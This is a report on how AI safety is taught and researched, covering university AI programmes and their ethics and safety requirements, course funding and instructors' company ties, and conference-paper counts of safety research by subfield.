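In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues looked for undergraduate AI programmes at 569 American institutions, which produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. They gathered the data with search tools and a language model, then checked by hand whether each programme was a major, a minor or something else. By April 2026 they had found 249 institutions (44%) with at least one AI programme. They counted 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors.

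Complete requirements were public for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. Of these, 25 majors (37.9%) and 21 minors (24.1%) require a course on responsible AI or AI ethics. Among the majors, ethics is required about as often as deep learning or natural language processing, but much less often than machine learning (77%) or general AI (92%).

Majors seem to require ethics in addition to technical courses rather than instead of them. Of the 25 majors that require ethics, 24 also require a general AI course, and 21 require both general AI and machine learning.

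The survey by Muzny and colleagues can't show how many majors require a course on safety, because safety isn't one of its 13 types of AI course. A required course on alignment would presumably have gone under "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI", and at least 14 majors require a miscellaneous course. The number of majors that require a safety course could therefore be higher or lower than the 25 with an ethics requirement.

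The figures also leave out required courses on general computing ethics and ethics taught inside other courses, such as two weeks on bias in a machine learning course.

Where an AI major requires an ethics course, the course is a small part of the degree. The average AI major takes up 65.5 of the 120 credits in a bachelor's degree, and 18.1 of the major's credits go to specific AI courses that every student takes. A three-credit ethics course would be about a sixth of those required AI credits, but only 2.5% of the whole degree.

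Muzny and colleagues covered only programmes in computing departments and colleges, so they probably missed some of the degrees that devote the most time to ethics. For example, San Diego State University's *New AI degree gives students tools to engage in a tech-driven future* (2025) describes a bachelor's degree in AI and human responsibility, which the university's College of Arts and Letters runs.

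The American figures also leave out China, where the numbers are larger. *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026) reports education ministry data showing that more than 600 universities there had launched undergraduate AI programmes by 2026. The ministry had approved 35 in 2018. There is no comparable count of what these programmes require, so the figures given here would miss any compulsory safety courses among them.

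### Programmes with safety in the name

The University of Florida's *Education* page describes a two-year "Interdisciplinary MS in AI Safety", which the university says would be the first of its kind. In August 2026 the university was still "developing" the degree and gave no application or start date. Students would earn three graduate certificates of three courses each, in ethics and society, safe AI, and governance, and finish with a project for an industry partner.

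A shorter programme in Spain, the International Programme on AI Evaluation: Capabilities & Safety, ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, with a final week in Valencia. An organiser's post, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, puts the workload at about 20 hours a week, or a quarter of a typical master's programme. Graduates receive a diploma from ValgrAI, a foundation in Valencia. The Universitat Politècnica de València calls its professor José Hernández-Orallo the driving force behind the programme.

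The diploma is the closest thing to a university qualification in AI safety that students have been able to earn, though it is unconfirmed whether the programme will run again. The organisers of the AI Evaluation Programme describe it as "a foundation for the first MSc in the field", so they evidently didn't know of an existing master's degree in AI evaluation and safety either.

Engineers at the University of York have taught a different kind of AI safety for longer. The university's *MSc module dedicated to safety assurance to start in April* (2023) announced a module on how to show that a robot or other autonomous system is safe enough to use. It covered how to verify machine learning software, how people interact with autonomous systems, and how to decide which risks are acceptable. Students could take it alone or as part of the *MSc Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a degree for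 people who work on products that can cause deaths.

York now offers a course called *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety (AISS)*, with three days of teaching in May 2027 and online study. It costs £2,250 and can count towards a postgraduate award. The course comes from the tradition of certifying aircraft and railways rather than from alignment research.

Several American universities prefer the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" for their graduate certificates. Georgia State University launched a certificate in trustworthy AI systems a year before ChatGPT. According to Spaces4Learning's *GSU Launches Graduate Certificate Program in Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), it covers AI, machine learning, cybersecurity and privacy, and its director knew of no other programme in trustworthy AI. George Mason University has a certificate in responsible AI, which teaches students to audit AI systems and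 keep them performing safely after deployment. The applications it covers include self-driving cars, air taxis and banking software.

These certificates overlap with AI safety, especially on robustness and security. They are much easier to set up than a degree because a certificate may need only four courses, some of which the university already teaches.

### How much safety the credits contain

A programme can devote fewer credits to safety than its name suggests. Florida's planned degree is a useful example because it has safety in its title and a simple structure. The university does not list credits for its courses, so the table assumes three for each course and three for the final project, the usual weight of an American graduate course.

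| Part of Florida's planned degree | Courses | Assumed credits | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-Technical Systems certificate | 3 | 9 | Ethics of new technologies, and AI's social, political and environmental context |
| Safe AI certificate | 3 | 9 | Technical and philosophical foundations of AI safety, from risk assessment to provably safe systems |
| AI Governance certificate | 3 | 9 | Governance within organisations, countries and the world |
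| Capstone project | 1 | 3 | Depends on the industry partner |
| Total | 10 | 30 | |

On a strict definition, 9 of the degree's 30 credits are in safety. The total rises to 18 if governance counts, and to 27 if ethics counts too. A student could add three more by doing the project on safety. The nine credits come from three courses, which is more than most universities offer on safety, but a student who expected a technical degree in AI safety would spend most of it on other subjects.

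The university seems to treat the whole degree as an ethics degree. It presents the programme as a response to "pressing ethical questions" and, in a diagram of its teaching, places all three certificates, including Safe AI, under AI ethics.

Credit-bearing certificates at George Washington University have the same problem. One, on trustworthy AI for decision-making systems, takes 12 credits. It requires three credits each in trustworthy AI, in data analytics or machine learning, and in the design of systems that involve both people and technology, plus a three-credit elective. The data analytics or machine learning requirement could be met by an ordinary machine learning course with no safety content.

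George Washington University's general certificate, the *Graduate Certificate in Artificial and Machine Learning (Online)*, covers the subject almost as much, though its name doesn't mention it. One of its four required courses is "AI, Security, Privacy, and Ethics". In both certificates, one course in four is explicitly about what can go wrong with AI, but the trustworthy AI certificate also includes the design course, where students can choose information policy.

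The university lists that certificate's course on trustworthy AI as a special-topics course, even though students must take it. This requirement gives the department a reason to keep teaching it, so it is probably more secure than special-topics courses usually are.

Some universities advertise safety as part of a programme without tying it to a particular course. King's College London promises "an emphasis on safe and trusted AI" in its *Artificial Intelligence MSc*. This could mean a compulsory module or a few examples in a lecture, and applicants would need the module list to tell which.

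### New degrees at Chicago, Imperial and Maryland

Universities announced several AI degrees in 2026, and they handle safety quite differently. The University of Chicago has the clearest requirement. *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a nine-month degree with five electives and four required core courses, one of which covers "AI security, safety and governance".

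That course is one of nine. If the instructor divided its time equally among the three subjects, safety would get about 4% of the coursework. The share could be larger, because students in other courses can also test their systems for failures. Batu Gundogdu, who teaches on the programme, wants graduates who can anticipate what might go wrong with an AI product. But none of the electives that the university has named so far is on safety. They cover subjects such as AI agents, biomedicine, asset management and quantum computation.

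Imperial College London's new master's degree, *AI, Economics and Policy*, covers how governments should regulate AI and how AI changes markets. Imperial's Business School and Department of Computing will teach it jointly. FE News' *Imperial launches first master’s degree to focus on the economic and policy* lists AI systems, competition, digital markets, and law and regulation among the subjects, and AI governance analyst and regulation specialist among the jobs it could lead to. Neither that article nor Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree focused on AI’s economic and policy*, which describes the degree in similar terms, mentions a module on safety. The subject may well come up, since graduates could end up writing rules for dangerous models, but a course on competition law won't teach them how to test those models.

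The University of Maryland's *UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI* (2026) describes a Bachelor of Arts in human-centered AI and a Bachelor of Science. The Bachelor of Arts belongs to the College of Arts and Humanities and includes some programming and machine learning. Its students can choose from seven specialisations, including ethics and "law, policy and governance", but none has safety in its name. The Bachelor of Science belongs to the computer science department and teaches students to build AI systems from the ground up.

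| Degree | First students | Who runs it | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, MS in Applied AI | Autumn 2027 | Physical Sciences Division and Data Science Institute | One of four core courses, shared with security and governance |
| Imperial, MSc in AI, Economics and Policy | September 2027 | Business School and Department of Computing | No safety module announced; the focus is regulation and economics |
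| Maryland, BA in human-centered AI | Autumn 2026 | College of Arts and Humanities | No safety specialisation; ethics and governance each have one |
| Maryland, BS in AI | Autumn 2027 | Department of Computer Science | Unconfirmed |

Maryland's split into two degrees could separate the students who build AI systems from those who study their effects. The university says it wants the two groups to learn from each other, and both degrees draw on courses from across its colleges. If the science degree doesn't require a course on how AI systems fail, the students best prepared to do technical safety research will have to learn about the subject on their own.

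Teaching has not yet begun on three of these four degrees. Their announcements describe planned curricula, which universities often change before the first lecture.

### Why ethics has degrees and safety doesn't

Degrees in AI ethics are older than almost all the safety courses counted earlier. Cambridge's student newspaper, Varsity, reported on a two-year part-time degree whose first students were to start in October 2021 (*University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*). This appears to be the Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society that Cambridge offers now, with applications open until 25 February 2027. The University of Leeds scheduled an MSc in AI Ethics and Society to begin in September 2026.

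Ethics has also become compulsory in some technical degrees outside the United States. According to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the University of Cyprus requires a course on AI ethics in its MSc in Artificial Intelligence, a programme set up in 2022 with EU funding.

The University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders* announces a one-year MSc in Law, Governance and AI from the university's politics department and law faculty. The first students are due in 2027–28.

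Staffing probably explains much of the difference. A degree needs several courses a year and enough professors to teach them. Most universities already employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists, who can each teach a course on AI from their own field. Leeds, for example, draws on more than ten disciplines. Most of the safety courses in the earlier table have only one instructor each, so few universities could offer a degree in safety even if students wanted one.

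Another explanation is that new degrees take time to approve. Muzny and colleagues estimate one to two years at an American university. Most of the known safety courses first appeared in autumn 2025 or later, so a department that saw high demand that term and immediately proposed a degree might not be able to offer it before 2027.

A track would be quicker to set up than a new degree. Muzny and colleagues found 118 AI concentrations, a category that includes tracks and specialisations, and these were the most common kind of AI programme in the survey. They suspect that departments like concentrations because they fit inside an existing degree and face fewer administrative hurdles. A computer science department could, in principle, combine courses on alignment, security, interpretability and AI policy into an AI safety track.

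UMass Amherst is one of the universities better placed to offer an AI safety track, with two courses on AI safety and a third on trustworthy AI. *CICS Expands AI Education with New Academic Concentrations* describes the undergraduate and graduate tracks that its computing college created for autumn 2026, but both cover AI as a whole. The undergraduate track formalizes a route that students were already following, which suggests that the college responded to existing demand. Three safety courses, one of them worth a single credit, would also be a weak basis for a separate track.

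### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

Professional bodies could push departments to teach safety by including it in model curricula. The main model curriculum for computer science is CS2023, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced jointly. It divides the field into 17 knowledge areas, including AI, and recommends how much time a degree should give to each.

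CS2023 allots AI 12 of its 270 core hours, or 4.4%. Those 12 hours are meant to cover all of AI, and they equal about a third of the class time in Harvard's safety course. Muzny and colleagues list the 12 units within the AI area, such as search, machine learning, planning, robotics and computer vision. None has "safety" or "alignment" in its name. The closest is "applications and societal impact", one of five units that CS2023 recommends for the core. If those five shared the 12 hours equally, it would get 2.4 hours, including the time spent on applications.

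A department could include all of these AI units without creating anything called AI safety, though safety could still appear among a unit's smaller topics and learning outcomes.

A separate safety unit was unlikely when the task force revised the AI area, because it had almost no university teaching on alignment to draw on. Princeton and Utah were only beginning to teach their first courses on the subject in September 2023, the date of the task force's draft (ACM, 2023). According to the draft, the task force revised the area partly because of AI's growth and its effects on society. It renamed the area, which the 2013 guidelines had called "Intelligent Systems", and put more emphasis on neural networks.

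Even if CS2023 had a safety unit, departments could ignore it. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* describes such curriculum guidelines as recommendations, though universities and colleges around the world use them. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying them in full.

The task force also kept the topics every graduate must know to a minimum and let programmes choose which other areas to focus on, according to ACM, IEEE Computer Society and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024). Kumar and Raj write in *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)* that this is because one size doesn't fit all. Some critics want still more flexibility. Muzny and colleagues cite a group of teachers at liberal arts colleges who argue that no model curriculum can suit every department and propose that each department adapt the guidelines to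 its own mission.

Accreditation rules have more force, because a department that breaks them can lose its accreditation. But if a rule on safety were as loose as ABET's rule on ethics, a department could still meet it with a few lectures.

The professional bodies revise their guidelines about once a decade, so the next full version may not appear until the early 2030s. Until then, a computer science department that makes safety compulsory will probably do so because its own professors voted for it.

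## Who pays for and teaches the courses, and does that bias them?

Universities seem to pay for most AI safety courses themselves, because the main cost is the time of people they already employ. Most of the known outside money comes from one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. AI companies have supplied guest speakers and software, and Harvard's instructor also works for an AI company. These ties could affect what students hear. Harvard's choice of speakers shows signs of company influence, but nobody has yet made the comparison that would show whether these courses are biased.

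### What a new course needs

The instructor's time is usually the main resource a course requires. A professor who starts a seminar has to give up another course or prepare the new one on top of existing work, often in the summer, when many American universities don't pay their professors.

A course with projects also needs assistants. Harvard listed four teaching fellows for its 2025 course, about one for every 16 students, and they had proposals, replications and research papers to read. A lecture course with a final exam could run with fewer assistants.

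Companies sometimes give courses free computing. Wang (2025), in *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students at UC San Diego access to Tinker, its service for training models. This helped make the homework, demonstrations and student projects possible. Wang adds that recognising a sponsor does not affect grading, content or academic policies.

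Even when a course has outside funding, the department has to agree to schedule it. The funding can make that easier by paying for someone else to teach the professor's usual classes, but it can't commit the department to repeating the course after the grant runs out.

### Open Philanthropy's course grants

Open Philanthropy used to give academics grants to develop new courses or turn existing ones into free online courses. Professors could propose courses on technical alignment research or the long-run effects of advanced AI, such as faster economic growth. Other eligible topics were engineered pandemics, global catastrophes in general, longtermism, and effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

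Coefficient Giving's grants could cover summer salary, teaching buyouts, graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. A mid-career professor could expect roughly $30,000–50,000. The funder capped university overheads at 10% of direct costs, so at least $40,000 of a $44,000 grant would go to the course.

Applicants sent Open Philanthropy a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. Recipients had to keep to the proposed topic but could change the outline. After the course, they had to send the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a short account of how the teaching went. Open Philanthropy hoped they would teach the course at least three times but didn't require it.

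Of the 17 entries on the list of past grantees, only four have AI, alignment or interpretability in the course title, and a fifth, "Computation and Humanity's Future", probably covers AI too. Eight are about effective altruism or longtermism. Only one of the 16 AI safety courses counted earlier, the University of Utah's, is on the list, so most of the growth since 2023 can't be due to these grants.

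Coefficient Giving has closed the programme for the foreseeable future, but professors can still ask it for money in other ways. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science researchers, describes a call for projects that help people start work on the risks of "transformative" AI. In-person and online courses are eligible. Grants vary widely in size but average around $300,000, and they often cover several years.

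A Coefficient Giving grantmaker has also invited professors and graduate students to run their own versions of Harvard's seminar. The grantmaker provided an interest form and said help with administrative costs might be available, but didn't promise to pay for professors' time, which is probably harder to find.

### What four grants paid for

The grant most clearly tied to a course in the earlier table is also the smallest of the four. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of Utah $31,773 for Daniel Brown to develop the course that Utah scheduled that autumn (*University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*). It also gave the university $140,000 for Brown's research.

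Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant over four years for course development, teaching and research at Princeton by two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. They had been working on optimization algorithms, and the grant was meant to help them explore a move into alignment. It is unconfirmed whether any of this money supported Hazan's 2023 seminar.

The $94,600 "course buyouts" grant to Johns Hopkins gives Professor Anqi Liu time to explore and prepare for AI safety work and pays for a retreat with her doctoral students, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*, a copy of the funder's database entry, dates the award to April 2025. The buyouts reduce Liu's teaching in the short term. She may later teach a safety course, but the grant doesn't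 require or pay for one.

The largest of the four grants, about 28 times the size of Utah's course grant, was for supporting student groups. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records $886,285 for Kairos, which offers these groups advice, workshops, residencies and mentorship. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* dates the grant to October 2024.

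Open Philanthropy later closed its own programme for university groups and handed most of the funding for AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos then combined funding and mentorship for student organisers in the Pathfinder Fellowship. Students therefore have a regular place to apply if they want to start a reading group, but a professor seeking money for a new course has to apply through a much broader call for proposals.

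### Is there anyone free to teach?

Buyout money helps only if the department can find someone else to teach the course the professor gives up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied this problem when computer science enrolment was still rising. Over the previous decade, student numbers had grown much faster than the number of professors, and some universities had begun to restrict access to computer science courses.

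CSET found little evidence that technology companies hiring professors away was the main cause of any shortage, though policymakers often blamed them. More new PhDs were going into industry, but the number entering academia each year had stayed fairly constant. Universities hadn't created enough new posts. CSET was cautious about the size of the problem and couldn't be certain that there was a shortage.

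It also warned that policies to increase research can reduce teaching. The Johns Hopkins grant is a small example, since it pays for a professor to spend time on safety work instead of teaching.

Enrolment has started to fall. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. The table uses data from departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the survey's totals and percentages.

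| | 2020 | 2025 | Change since 2020 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's students | about 96,000 | 122,555 | +27.7% | −4.1% |
| Assistant professors | 915 | 1,100 | +20.2% | −6.6% |
| Associate professors | 724 | 908 | +25.4% | −1.1% |
| Full professors | 1,316 | 1,310 | −0.5% | −5.4% |
| All three ranks | 2,955 | 3,318 | about +12% | about −5% |

The number of professors fell by slightly more than enrolment in 2025, so the drop in students may not have made it easier to spare a professor for a small seminar. The comparison is rough, because the student figures come from 83 departments and the faculty figures come from 89 and include professors of computer engineering and information, but it gives no sign that the average professor had fewer students than the year before.

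The pressure is greatest at public universities. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* reports a median of 41.2 bachelor's students per tenure-track professor in public departments, compared with 22.8 in private ones. A typical public department therefore has a harder time justifying a graduate seminar for 20 people, especially if the same professor could teach an introductory course to 200.

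Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. When departments explained why a post at any level had stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned it down (46% of cases). They cited a lack of suitable candidates in only 21% of cases.

These figures partly support CSET's view of poaching. Only 7.5% of the professors who left went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another academic post. But the survey summary doesn't include where candidates who refused an offer went, and some may well have chosen companies. Creating more posts, as CSET suggested, won't help much if departments can't fill the ones they have.

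Departments plan to keep hiring and expect about 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but they may find that hard to afford. Computer science master's enrolment fell by roughly 26% in 2025, and the Computing Research Association expects the decline to affect departments' income. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reports that undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions continued to fall, dropping 8.4% in spring 2026, although undergraduate enrolment as a whole grew.

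Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* reports that Princeton is hiring fewer teaching assistants, partly because there are fewer majors to teach, and that budget limits have also reduced the number of undergraduate graders. A department in that position could have a professor free to teach a safety course but lack the staff for projects like Harvard's.

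### Instructors with ties to AI companies

Barak is the only instructor in the earlier table known to work for an AI company while teaching. Harvard's course page disclosed his job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest and told students they could raise any concern with him, the other staff or the engineering school's administration. Barak added that he would be pleased if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

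Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that, because of his job, he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods better than other companies'. He was trying to include other perspectives but wasn't yet sure how well he was succeeding. One reader, Aaron Scher, was surprised that outside speakers were hard to get and suggested cold emails, which he said often work in AI safety. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed guests from other organisations. He said he didn't want a series of "canned talks" and chose people he thought would fit the rest of the course.

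Harvard's schedule lists ten guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which studies how models might deceive people. None is listed under a university, a government or a group that campaigns against AI companies. Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, is the seventh person on Barak's list but isn't named on the schedule.

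The choice of speaker matters more for some subjects than for others. An OpenAI researcher who explains an interpretability method has little reason to mislead students about it. But OpenAI also supplied the guest for the session on content policies, and its chief economist was the guest for the one on AI's economic effects. The company has a direct interest in how people see both subjects.

For its economics session, the 2026 course instead listed two Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, as guests (Barak, 2026). Stanford's CS120, which returned in autumn 2025, had a more even mix, with two academics and two people from OpenAI scheduled in its first five weeks (Stanford, 2025).

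Class discussions can also influence the company. After his students wrote their own rules for how a model should behave, Barak said the discussion might inform his thinking about changes to OpenAI's specification. Students may welcome the chance to affect a real product, but it also means the session was useful to Barak's other employer.

One commenter on LessWrong had a more serious objection than the choice of guests, worrying that instructors close to a company like OpenAI would dismiss the danger of AI capable of recursive self-improvement and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass AI firms. OpenAI has written about developing and deploying such AI, and the commenter compared the danger to that of creating mirror life, synthetic bacteria that could escape natural defences.

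Harvard's schedule doesn't fit that description very well. It had a full session on recursive self-improvement and another on scheming and deception, and students had read *AI 2027* in the first week. But judging by their titles, the readings for the self-improvement session are mostly about whether progress would speed up, how fast, and what it would do to the economy. None is obviously an argument that companies shouldn't try to build such systems, which was the commenter's real point, though the lecture may have covered it.

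Another commenter thought a tie to OpenAI was acceptable if the instructor made clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial, or at least that many reasonable people consider what these companies do highly irresponsible. Harvard's note disclosed Barak's job but didn't mention those objections, so he would have had to raise them in class to meet this condition. At least one student found the course too uncritical of the industry, though few seem to have felt unable to disagree.

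The same commenter thought it mattered less that moderately concerned professors run safety courses than that very concerned researchers seldom hold the university posts needed to run one. The commenter blamed the way computer science and machine learning departments select people.

General hiring figures make this plausible, although they don't separate out safety researchers. Of the new assistant professors whose previous position the Computing Research Association reports, 38% came from postdoctoral posts, 34% from other universities and 17% straight from a PhD, leaving at most 11% from industry or anywhere else. Moving into a tenure-track job after several years at a company or a small nonprofit is therefore unusual.

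Joint appointments like Barak's are one way round this, but they create the conflict of interest that worried the first commenter. If Harvard had barred professors with company jobs from teaching AI safety, it would probably have had no course in 2025. A university could reduce the risk of bias by asking a second instructor without company ties to choose some of the readings and guests.

### Could one funder shape the subject?

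A funder can influence a field without dictating a syllabus, because it chooses which proposals to support and professors can guess what it wants. Open Philanthropy asked for alignment courses that discussed the risks, "especially potential existential risks". A professor who thought such risks distracted from present harms could still have applied, but might reasonably have expected a better chance of funding elsewhere.

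The same organisation has also funded student groups, course development, graduate students' research and professors' time. A student could join a group it funds, take a course it helped develop and then do a PhD with its money. This can narrow the range of views a student meets, even if each grant is reasonable on its own.

An older version of the grants page listed seven courses that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for but would have been excited to fund. According to a footnote, four of them had instructors who worked for organisations that had received its grants. One of the four was a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley centre was among the grantees. The overlap may only mean that few people taught these subjects, and a funder interested in them would naturally have supported many of those who did.

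The course grants probably had little effect on what students now learn. The funder invited "critical" perspectives, let professors rewrite their outlines and has now stopped taking applications. Brown, the one grantee in the earlier table, also doesn't seem to have adapted his teaching to please a donor, since Utah's description of his course doesn't mention existential risk.

The newer call for proposals could conflict more with ordinary teaching. One stated aim is to bring new talent into work on the risks of transformative AI, though discussion of positive effects is also welcome. A professor can help students into such work without pressing them to agree with the funder. But if the professor has to show results to renew a large grant, a student who decides that the risks are exaggerated might look like a failure, even if they studied the question carefully.

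Handing the student groups to Kairos spreads the decisions a little more widely, since Kairos's staff now choose which organisers to support. But the groups are still not financially independent of the original funder, which gave Kairos an $886,285 grant. The courses would depend less on that funder if universities paid for them from their own budgets, or if several funders with different views shared the cost.

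### What would show that a syllabus is biased?

The number of company papers on a reading list isn't enough to show bias. Harvard assigned five papers before its session on how developers train language models: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies developed many of these methods, so an instructor with no ties to them might have chosen much the same papers. Henderson's Princeton course also assigned work from OpenAI, including the study of reward models by Gao and colleagues.

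Leaving a topic out of a course doesn't prove bias, since another course may cover it, as with fairness at Princeton. Harvard's course had several sessions on governance, while UC San Diego's had none, although Wang isn't known to work for an AI company. One would expect the opposite if an instructor's company job always led to less teaching about rules for companies.

A better test would look at how a course treats questions in which its instructor or funder has a stake. Researchers could list these questions in advance, such as whether companies should stop building more capable systems, whether governments should make safety tests compulsory, and whether existential risk deserves more attention than present harms. They would then check whether each syllabus assigns a strong argument on each side. The checkers shouldn't know who taught or funded the course.

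Researchers studying bias in these courses would need class recordings as well as reading lists, because a professor can assign a critical article and then dismiss it in class. Harvard's public lecture videos provide such recordings for at least one course. If students agreed to share their marked essays, graders from another university could re-mark them to check whether students who disagreed with the instructor had received lower grades for work of similar quality.

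Researchers could measure a grant's effect by comparing the professor's original outline with the course as taught. Coefficient Giving should have both for the courses it funded, because it asked for one before the grant and the other afterwards. Applicants it turned down would make an even better comparison, since they also wanted to teach these subjects. If they taught much the same courses without the money, the grants probably had little effect on content.

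The effect of company jobs on teaching will be harder to measure while Barak is the only known case. He chose his own readings and speakers, and he already had views about what matters in AI safety. Even a syllabus that clearly favoured OpenAI's approach wouldn't show whether the job changed his opinions or he took it because of them.

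## What share of AI research papers is about safety?

At three leading machine learning conferences, 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 are about AI safety, up from 1.5% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2019. Other estimates from the past few years range from about 2% to 12%. They differ mostly because researchers define safety differently, divide by different sets of papers and stop counting in different years.

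### The count at three conferences

The 8.3% comes from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow and centres on misalignment and the most advanced models, so a paper on a biased hiring tool would go under ethics and fairness. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. BlueDot Impact partly funded the work, and the compilers have published their data, code and prompts.

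| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 isn't in the table because it hadn't taken place by early October. It is usually the largest of the three conferences, but adding it probably wouldn't change the 2026 figure much, because safety's share has been similar at all three.

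The conferences have grown quickly, so some of the extra safety papers would have appeared even if interest in safety had stayed the same. In 2023, 101 of 6,619 papers were on safety, or 1.53%. At that share, about 183 of the 11,979 papers in 2026 would have been on safety. There were actually 999, so about 816 of them are due to the higher share.

The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so much of the work presented in 2024 dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release. This timing is consistent with ChatGPT having drawn researchers to the subject, but can't prove it.

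The count also leaves out a lot of safety research, including workshop papers, preprints, reports, blog posts and papers that the conferences rejected. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout. If reviewers became more favourable to safety papers, the share would have risen even if researchers' submissions hadn't changed.

### A second count, at ten conferences

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share about safety was 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. These figures are very close to those above.

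The match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two counts were independent. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, the four classes are almost the same, and Silva used later versions of the same DeepSeek model. A mistake in this shared approach would probably affect both counts.

Silva checked the labels, partly by giving a sample of papers to a model from a different family, Gemma 4. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek agreed for 98% of papers on whether the main subject was safety or ethics. They agreed for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper or only a side note, but most papers were judged to have it as a real goal, so two models guessing independently would often have matched too. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the paper's authors then reviewed the disputed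 cases and sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34.

These checks make it unlikely that the rise is a labelling error, but the exact percentages are less certain. Silva counted 3,172 safety papers (4.6% of the total) before removing those that treat safety as a minor topic, and 2,182 (3.1%) afterwards.

According to Silva's totals, the two conferences in the earlier example, ICLR and ICML, together accepted 3,401 papers in 2023, so they grew about three and a half times by 2026. Safety's share grew about five and a half times, so it was the larger factor, but the growth of the conferences mattered more than the yearly table suggests.

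The two counts agree less about what safety researchers study.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
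| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Everything else | 18 | 115 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability is the largest subfield in both counts, with 28% of safety papers at the three conferences and 35% in Silva's count. But the three-conference count includes more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness as Silva's. Robustness is also its largest subfield in 2020–22, whereas Silva puts more than half of the 2020 safety papers under interpretability. Each count includes only about 30 safety papers from 2020, so decisions about a few borderline papers could change which subfield was largest.

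Few papers cover some of the topics that worry people most about advanced AI. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 101 of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences and 28 of Silva's 2,182. University courses can emphasize different topics. Governance took up a third of Harvard's 2025 sessions but was the subject of only 26 papers at the three conferences in eight years.

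*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also found growth, using a different method. It grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic and listed safety among the areas that grew between 2020 and 2025.

### What happens under a broader definition

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main computational linguistics conferences. They counted work on discrimination, hate speech, false information, harmful content and malicious uses as safety. By this definition, about 600 papers (9%) were about safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 (roughly 12%) in 2025.

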